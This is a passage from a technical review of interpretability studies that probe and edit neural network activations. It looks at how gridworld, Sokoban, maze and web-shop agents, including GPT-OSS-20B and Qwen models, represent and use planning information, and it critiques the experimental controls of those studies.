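The probe for all 25 distances is better evidence, because its low errors on detour cells suggest that the network has combined facts about the goal and the walls. But a network with random weights might combine them too, and Luo and colleagues do not report results for one. Their findings support the claim that the activations contain action values that account for obstacles, but don't show how much of this is due to training.

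### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

For their central result, Luo and colleagues compare the probe's top move with the move the model prefers in the same state. They call a mismatch value-policy dissociation. The table below shows the probe's accuracy, calculated from their counts, when the model chose well and when it chose badly. WebShop is their simulated web shop, where the choice is between two products.

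| Setting and model | Model right | Probe right | Probe right and model wrong | Probe's accuracy when the model is right | Probe's accuracy when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 97.9% | 58.3% | 96% | 99% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.3% | 99.7% | 37.5% | 100% | 99% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.2% | 98.2% | 34.2% | 100% | 96% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7% | 84.3% | 43.9% | 83% | 86% |
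| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 55.2% | 82.3% | 39.8% | 77% | 89% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 49.9% | 80.2% | 39.8% | 81% | 79% |

On the grid, the probe was right and the model wrong in 34.2% to 58.3% of states. The reverse happened in at most 1.8%. Luo and colleagues emphasise this asymmetry, but it follows from the two accuracies alone:

P(probe right, model wrong) − P(probe wrong, model right) = P(probe right) − P(model right).

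For Qwen2.5-7B, both sides are 56.5 percentage points. Any accurate predictor would produce the same pattern when paired with an agent that often errs. Breadth-first search on the known map, for example, is always right by definition. If it replaced the probe, the gaps for the three models would equal their error rates of 58.6%, 37.7% and 35.8%. The probe's gaps are almost the same.

The last two columns show that the probe does about as well on the models' errors as on their good moves, and for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop it does better. If the models erred because their activations lacked the right values, the probe should do worse on errors, so missing information is a poor explanation for the errors on these states. However, the prompt still contains the relevant facts when a model errs, so a probe that only combined those facts would also keep its accuracy. A linear probe can recover the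 best move in both cases, but this does not show that the model evaluated its moves and then disregarded the evaluation.

This problem is especially clear in Qwen2.5-7B, which chose a best move in 41.4% of states. Guessing randomly among four directions would do about as well in an open 5×5 room with the goal at the centre. Either the model computes nearly perfect move values but barely uses them, or the probe computes much of this information itself. A linear probe on the facts in the prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

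Some of the errors in the table may also be less clear-cut than they appear. The labels count unseen cells as free, so a cautious move can count as wrong. The models must also answer with the coordinates of the next cell instead of a direction. If a model favours UP but adds 1 to the wrong coordinate, the error is in writing the answer and has little to do with how the model values moves.

A simple shortcut is harder to use in the shop, because no formula gives a product's value. The models' preferred product was better than the alternative only about half the time, whereas the probe ordered the pair correctly in at least 80% of cases. Word matching was again a strong baseline. The labels are less exact, since they depend on how well the model shops after the click. GPT-OSS-20B bought something in only 41% of its 15-step episodes.

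Qwen2.5-7B earned a higher average reward in the shop than the larger Qwen model (0.509 against 0.293), although the larger model navigated the grid better. Qwen2.5-7B earned more mainly because it bought something more often. Doubling the number of steps changed both averages by less than 0.01.

### Why linear probes succeed in one study and fail in the other

Arghal and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS-20B encodes the map non-linearly, while Luo and colleagues decode a map from the same model with linear probes. Several features of the tests, rather than the network, can explain the difference.

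The input format is probably the main reason that the linear map probe of Arghal and colleagues does worse than their two-layer one. The linear probe receives a cell's coordinates as two extra numbers, so it cannot mark scattered walls whatever the activations contain. Their distance probes don't have this limitation because they predict one number per board. For distance, the linear probe has a slightly higher R² than the two-layer probe before the reasoning and a clearly higher one after it. If the model stored spatial information only in a non-linear form, the two-layer probe should predict distance better too.

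The tasks in the prompts also differ. Luo and colleagues write out the goal's coordinates, so the model only has to carry two digits forward to the final token. Arghal and colleagues draw the board in symbols, so the model has to find one G among up to 225 cells and work out its row and column. Their boards have up to nine times as many cells as those of Luo and colleagues, and their routes can be more than 50 moves long.

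The labels also differ in difficulty. On a partly seen 5×5 board with few known obstacles, most distances equal the Manhattan distance, which a linear probe can easily predict. Ranking four moves is also easier than predicting a long route's exact length.

The choice of token probably matters least, since both studies probe the model at the end of the prompt, after it has processed the whole board.

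Long and Lin (2025) give further reason to doubt that language models generally store positions non-linearly. They trained probes on a synthetic dataset of object positions and report evidence that the models encode these positions linearly. The most direct test would be to refit the probes on the published GPT-OSS-20B activations with separate weights for every cell, as Luo and colleagues did. If the linear probe then performed nearly as well as the two-layer one, little evidence would remain for a non-linear map.

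### Separating wrong beliefs from wrong choices

Luo and colleagues use the oracle's values, so a model that acts on different values would appear not to use the information it has. Okcu and colleagues instead use one-step inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the state values that best explain the agent's observed moves. They use a probe to estimate the agent's beliefs, as a probability q(s) for each state it might be in.

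They then split the expected regret of a move into two parts. With standard definitions, if Q(s, a) is the estimated value of the state that action a leads to from s, the regret of the chosen action a_t is

E_q[max_a Q(s, a)] − E_q[Q(s, a_t)].

This equals the sum of

- the expected value of perfect state information, E_q[max_a Q(s, a)] − max_a E_q[Q(s, a)], and
- the belief-action gap, max_a E_q[Q(s, a)] − E_q[Q(s, a_t)].

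Suppose a probe on an agent in the walled 5×5 grid gives equal probability to the agent being at (2,3) and at (4,3), and the agent values a state at minus its distance from the goal. If the agent knew its position, it could always move to a cell four moves from the goal. Without that knowledge, its best moves are UP and DOWN, which leave five moves on average, so the missing information adds one move. If it goes LEFT, six moves remain. The belief-action gap is the one extra move compared with going UP or DOWN, because the agent could have avoided it without knowing more.

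This split is more precise than a count of states where the probe is right and the model wrong, but it depends on two estimates. If a model keeps making the same mistake, inverse reinforcement learning may treat the mistake as a preference and assign a high value to where it leads. The gap then shrinks, although the model is no better at reaching the goal. An error in the probe widens the gap if it makes a sensible move look inconsistent with the agent's beliefs.

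*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) addresses that last objection in its study of games. A probe may capture only part of a richer representation that governs the model's actions, so a weak link between the probe and the actions may mean that the probe is a poor approximation. The paper argues that the gap would remain even then, because a model that doesn't fully use an accurate and readily accessible estimate has failed to turn available information into good actions.

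If a belief-action gap is any case where an agent chooses a worse move despite having accurate and accessible information about the best one, then every mistake on a fully visible gridworld board counts, because the prompt contains that information. Finding such gaps would not require a probe. The definition is useful only if "accessible" means accessible to the layers that choose the action, which a probe's accuracy cannot establish.

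The paper also finds the same gap when the models state their beliefs in words, which is stronger evidence because it does not depend on a probe. The grid studies could add a similar check by asking the model how many moves would remain after each action. If the model answered correctly but still chose a worse move, that would be evidence of a gap that a shortcut in the probe could not explain. If it answered incorrectly while the probe gave the right numbers, the probe's success would need another explanation.

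## Testing whether the agent uses what the probe reads

A network can carry information that never affects its output. Suppose the last layer computes a score for each action as z = Uh, where h is the list of activations and U is a matrix of weights. Changing the activations by d changes the scores by Ud. If Ud = 0, changing the activations along d by any amount has no effect on the agent's move, but it does change the output of a linear probe with weights w if w · d ≠ 0.

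A probe can read information that the agent doesn't use. Networks pass much of their input from layer to layer, so the board may still be decodable at a point where no later layer needs it. The information may sit at a token that has no effect on the rest of the computation, or appear only after the move has been determined. The probe may also be reading something that merely correlates with what the agent uses, as Manhattan distance correlates with true distance. To test whether the agent uses the information, researchers change the activations and check whether the agent's move changes as expected.

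### Copying, adding and erasing

There are three common ways to edit activations:

- **Copying**, or activation patching. Researchers run the agent on two grids that differ in one respect, such as the position of the goal, and overwrite some of the activations in one run with those from the other.
- **Adding.** They add a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations, h′ = h + αw, which raises the probe's output. The number α sets the strength of the edit.
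- **Erasing.** They remove the part of the activations that the probe reads, h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w. The probe then gives the same output in every state. A second probe may still find the information along another direction, so researchers refit and repeat until no new probe succeeds.

The planning oracle shows in advance what the agent should do if it uses the edited information. For example, in the 5×5 grid with the three-cell wall in front of the goal at (3,5), an edit could make the activations represent the goal at (5,5) instead. At (2,3), an agent that plans with this information should switch from UP to DOWN. At (5,3), it should keep going RIGHT, because RIGHT is optimal for both goals. If the edit merely confused the agent, there would be no reason to expect this pattern. An agent that ignored walls wouldn't follow it either, since it would go DOWN at (2,3) both before and after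 the edit.

For erasure, the oracle gives an upper limit on how well an agent can perform without goal information. In an open 5×5 room with the agent at the centre and the goal equally likely to be in any other cell, UP is optimal for 10 of the 24 goals, and no other move is optimal for more. An agent without goal information can therefore choose an optimal move at most 41.7% of the time. If the edited agent still chose an optimal move 95% of the time, it would have to be using information about the goal's location that the edit didn't remove.

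The distance from the current cell doesn't determine the best move, so a useful edit changes how the distances remaining after each of the four moves compare. Adding 2 to all four distances is a good control because it keeps their order the same and so should not change the agent's move.

### Redirecting the Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* has the clearest positive result. Its one-square probes have a separate set of weights for each label, such as "up" or "never". The researchers added these weights to the agent's activations at chosen squares to make it take a worse route.

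The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. In one set, the agent can walk either route to the part of the board with the boxes. In the other, it can push the last box to its target along either route. Without an edit, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the "never" weights to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or the box had moved there. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

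Each set had 200 levels, made from 25 designs, each in eight orientations. As a control, the researchers made the same edits with weights from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar size. They used five trained and five random probes. The table gives the average success rates.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
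|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained directions clearly matter, but the random ones also succeed surprisingly often. For the agent's route at layer 3, the random probes succeed in 27.8% of levels on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points. Since no rate can be below zero, a spread this wide means that at least one of the five random probes succeeded in more than 60% of the levels. Random probes probably succeed because the researchers also choose where to edit. Unusual activations along the whole short route may be enough to make the agent avoid it, whatever their direction.

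A further experiment supports this. When the researchers edited only the long route and left the short one alone, the success rate fell much more for the agent's route than for the box's. They suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding squares marked "never". The 98.8% is therefore strong evidence that the agent uses the "never" label and weaker evidence that it uses the direction label. For boxes, the direction label seems to matter more.

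The edits also changed parts of the plan that the researchers had not touched. In their illustrated examples, they edited a single square of the long route, and four steps later the probe decoded the rest of that route from the agent's activations. This would be harder to explain if the edit had only forced the next move.

The researchers could also make the agent play better. They designed 200 more corridor levels, in which pushing the box at the entrance straight onto its target blocks the way. The agent solved none without extra time to think, but the vast majority with it. Adding the probe's direction at the corridor entrance, at the box, or at both let the agent solve levels without the extra time. The researchers supplied the crucial first part of the plan, but the agent still had to complete the level itself.

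How well each edit worked depended on the layer. At layer 2, editing the agent's planned step into the corridor worked very well, while editing the box's planned push did no better than a random direction. At layer 3, editing the push worked much better than editing the step. A researcher who had tried only box edits at layer 2 could have concluded that the agent doesn't use its box plan, although the same kind of edit works at layer 3.

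The agent began to benefit from extra thinking time early in training, just as the probes' scores were rising. This is also evidence that the agent uses the plan, but it is much weaker than the evidence from the edits, because many abilities improve together during training.

### Moving the goal in the maze network

Researchers partly controlled where the maze agent went by changing its 11 cheese-tracking channels by hand or by combining activations from separate runs. Because the edited information is a location, the oracle supplies the shortest path to the square the researchers chose as the new target.

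They measured control by the probability that the agent's policy gives to the moves on that path. A plain product of these probabilities would make distant squares look hard to reach simply because the path is longer. If every correct move has a probability of 0.9, a path of 4 moves has a probability of 0.66 and a path of 20 moves only 0.12. They therefore used the geometric mean,

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

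which is 0.9 in both cases.

The agent always starts at the bottom left. Retargeting worked less well for squares farther from the path between the start and the top right corner. Path length alone cannot explain this, because the geometric mean corrects for it. A more plausible explanation is that the network has several context-dependent goals and the edits affect only one of them. The pull towards the top right corner would then remain and compete with the new target.

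Squares near the usual path are easier targets because the unedited agent already tends to go there. The proper measure of an edit is therefore how much it raises the agent's probability of reaching a square. The researchers mapped this probability with and without the edits. Their results support the claim that the channels influence where the agent goes, but don't show that the agent would go to every square the channels mark.

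### Patching GPT-OSS-20B

Arghal and colleagues found it much harder to affect a language model's behavior by changing decodable information. They took their filtered pairs of 7×7 grids, which share no optimal action, and copied activations from the run on one grid into the run on the other, in both directions. They did this at four places in the text: all the grid tokens, only the changed cells, the tokens just before the reasoning, and the tokens just after it. Their probes read activations at the last two places.

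When the researchers patched layer 7, 15 or 23 alone, the model's action changed in 0 of 456 runs. They report that it always changed when they patched every layer at once. In a control where both grids called for the same action, the action stayed the same in all 144 runs. They conclude that no single tested layer holds the information that determines the action, and that this information is probably distributed across layers.

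Overwriting every layer is almost certain to change the model's action, so that result is weak evidence of where the information is. Suppose the researchers overwrite the activations at the changed cells, at every layer, before the model starts its reasoning. The two prompts are identical up to the first changed cell, so the activations before it already match. The model computes everything after that from the overwritten activations, just as if the other grid had been typed into the prompt. Its action then has to change, because it already chose an optimal action on each grid and the two grids share no optimal action.

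Patching every layer at the token just before the action is no more informative. The model computes its next output from the last layer at that token, so the patch copies the answer.

Arghal and colleagues call all-layer replacement always effective in their appendix, but in the main text they say that it worked only at the grid tokens or at the token immediately before the action. If the main text is right, replacing every layer at the tokens where their map probe reads had no effect. That would be more interesting than either headline number, because it would mean that the model does not need the activations from which the probe decodes the map. It would not be surprising, though, since the model can still attend to the grid tokens while it reasons.

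The single-layer failures (0 of 456) are weaker evidence than they appear. If researchers patch the grid at layer 15, later tokens have already taken in the original grid through the earlier layers, so the model receives conflicting information. Layer 23 may be an even worse choice. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers, so if the numbering starts at 0, layer 23 is the last. Changing its output at an earlier token could not affect the answer, because no later layer could use the change. If the runs were split evenly among the layers, about a third of the 456 would then have been negative whatever the model represents.

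The control with 144 stable runs doesn't resolve this, because a patch with no effect would also pass it. If the patch does have an effect, the control would show that it leaves the model intact. Measuring the shift in the action's probability would have been more sensitive than checking whether the action changed.

### Steering the values of moves

Luo and colleagues edited the value of each move, so we can tell from their edits which action should follow. They tried to make the model more likely to choose the move that the probe ranked first. They mainly wanted to find out which direction to push the activations in.

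The obvious choice is the probe's own direction. If the probe computes the four remaining distances as Wh + b, the smallest edit that changes them by δv is

d = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺ δv,

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse. The alternative, which they call Natural Value Transport, uses the way activations change when the values really change. On the grid, they took their pairs of prompts with one cell either blocked or free and fitted a matrix B that predicts the difference in activations from the difference in decoded distances, Δh ≈ BΔv, and used the edit d = Bδv.

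A small example shows why the two directions can differ. Suppose one activation is h₁ = v + n and another is h₂ = n, where v is the value and n is unrelated to it. A probe recovers v exactly as h₁ − h₂, so its direction is (1, −1). But when v itself rises by 1, only h₁ changes, so the natural direction is (1, 0). The smallest probe edit that raises the decoded value by 1 is (½, −½), which also lowers h₂ and so changes n. A later layer that reads only h₁ would receive just half of the intended change in value.

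To measure the effect, Luo and colleagues calculated how much the log-probability of the preferred move rose relative to the alternative as they increased the strength of the edit. They compared five edits:

- The probe edit, at the size that the probe implies, had little effect at any layer.
- The probe edit, enlarged to the size of the natural edit, worked at some layers but showed no consistent pattern across tasks.
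- The natural edit had a more consistent effect, mainly in later layers.
- A shuffled version of the natural edit did not reproduce this pattern consistently. On the grid, they shuffled the pairing between value changes and activation changes before fitting B. In their simulated web shop, they shuffled the coordinates of the fitted edit.
- A random direction of the same size did not reproduce it consistently either.

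The probe edit was therefore weak partly because of its size. The shuffled and random controls show that size alone does not explain why the natural edit succeeded.

The model then played 100 held-out maps. At each step, the probe picked the best move and the natural edit pushed the model towards it.

| Model | Success without edit | Success with edit | Episodes with loops | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
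| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.14 | 0.30 | 85% → 64% | 24.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.58 | 0.64 | 43% → 38% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.68 | 41% → 32% | 37.3% |

The average reward in the web shop also rose for all three models, from 0.473 to 0.501, from 0.417 to 0.458 and from 0.358 to 0.452.

The 16-point gain for the smallest model is fairly convincing, but the gains of 6 and 9 points are less certain. If the runs with and without the edit were independent, the standard error of each difference would be about 7 points. Using the same maps for both runs makes the comparison more precise, by an amount that depends on how many maps the edit changed from failures to successes and how many from successes to failures.

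Luo and colleagues compare these success rates only with those of unedited runs. They report the shuffled and random controls for the shift in preference, but not for success. The missing controls matter most for the smallest model, because it often gets stuck in loops and almost any disturbance could help it break out. Part of the gain may also come from the rule that replaces invalid moves with the probe's best valid one. Running the same procedure with random edits would separate these effects.

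The natural edit may also partly encode that a wall is in the way, because the paired grid prompts differ in a wall. An edit derived from moving the goal while leaving the walls in place could produce the same change in values without this cue. If both edits shifted the model's choices equally, that would strengthen the case that the model uses values.

Even so, Luo and colleagues changed GPT-OSS-20B's moves by editing one layer at one token, though on smaller boards and with a different prompt. The failure of the single-layer patches therefore doesn't mean that single-layer edits cannot steer this model.

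### Bad edits and unnatural activations

Almost any result of an intervention has more than one plausible explanation. An edit may fail to change the agent's behaviour because it was too weak, at the wrong layer, or in a direction that later layers do not use. Even when the behaviour does change, the edit may have pushed the network into a state that never occurs naturally, in which case the new behaviour reveals little about how the network normally works.

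The first half of this objection is hard to answer for most of the negative results above. In the maze network, for example, changing only one of the cheese channels would leave the others marking the cheese's real position. A failed edit is much more informative if an edit of the same kind and size, at the same place, succeeds with information the agent is known to use. The experiment with GPT-OSS-20B lacks such a positive control.

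The second half partly applies to the grid results of Luo and colleagues. At strength 1, their edit is meant to widen the gap between two moves' remaining distances by one. In any real state, the distances after two legal moves differ by 0 or 2. Yet they used a strength of 12.5 for both Qwen models and 4 for GPT-OSS-20B. If the preferred move already leads by 2, the edit targets a lead of 14.5 or 6. The actual change in activations may be less extreme, because the penalty on large weights shrinks B. The models also almost never produced an invalid direction, so the edits did not break them. But a model that needs such a large edit is not following these values the way a planner would.

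The objection is weaker against the Sokoban results. The researchers varied the strength of their edits and found that they succeeded less often when too weak or too strong. Editing more squares of the long route helped at low strength and hurt at high strength. They attribute the failures at high strength to activations outside the agent's normal range. If the edits worked only by disrupting the agent, it would be odd for stronger edits to succeed less often. Disruption also doesn't explain well why an agent would complete a difficult puzzle after an edit, or solve one that it otherwise fails.

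### Changing the goal code before training

Researchers can avoid unnatural activations by changing the agent's input before training instead of editing the trained network, because the agent then learns to work with that input. Sakib and colleagues did this with agents that learn from recorded journeys through simulated mazes. Each agent receives its own state and a code for the goal. In the main version, the code lists the exact distances from 256 landmarks to the goal.

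The researchers replaced the exact distances in the goal code with random numbers. Each goal cell had its own fixed list, so the code still identified the goal but contained no distances. In a large maze where the agent controls a four-legged robot, the average success rate was 31.9% with the random code and 30.0% with the exact distances. The 95% confidence interval for the difference (random minus exact) runs from −4.9 to +8.8 points, so exact distances could still improve the success rate by a few points.

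They also added increasing amounts of noise to the exact distances. With the strongest noise of one kind, nearby goals kept almost exactly the right order, while distant goals tended towards the reverse order. Success fell by only 6.4 points with one learning algorithm and 5.1 with another, and neither drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. In this set-up, the agents seem to need little more from the goal code than the goal's identity.

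The same random code had a very different effect when it described the agent's own position. Sakib and colleagues added the code to the agent's observation, giving each cell the agent could occupy its own list of numbers, and success rose to about 71%. Adding exact distances instead gave about 65%, so the benefit doesn't come from distance information. Only two of the 29 numbers in the agent's original observation give its position, and the code makes different positions easier to tell apart. Exact distances do this less well because they are nearly the same for neighbouring cells.

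Other results fit this explanation. Adding sine and cosine functions of the robot's coordinates, without any information about the maze, raised success from 32.2% to 83.9%. Widening the network that chooses the actions made no difference. Related changes did not help in mazes where the agent is a simple point and its observation has only four numbers.

This result matters for probing because it shows that an agent can receive perfect distance information and do no better than an agent without it. It doesn't directly test what one trained agent uses, because Sakib and colleagues trained a separate agent with each code, and two agents can reach the same success rate in different ways. The agent with exact distances may rely on them, while the agent with random codes may learn the routes to each goal from the recorded journeys. One could test whether an agent relies on exact distances by training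 it on them and corrupting them only at test time.

Whether distances help also depends on how the network reads them. The agents above receive the goal code alongside their state. Sakib and colleagues also tried cross-attention, which lets the agent use its current state to select which landmarks to read. This raised success with exact distances from 30.0% to 63.2%, but success with a learned approximation of the distances rose only from 32.2% to 36.1%.

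Even then, the agents do not seem to calculate routes by adding up distances through landmarks. Sakib and colleagues examined attention in two trained agents that use cross-attention. The landmark on the shortest route through landmarks received 1.59 and 1.43 times as much attention as expected by chance. The landmark nearest the goal received 2.52 and 1.85 times as much, so the agents mostly attended to the area around the goal.
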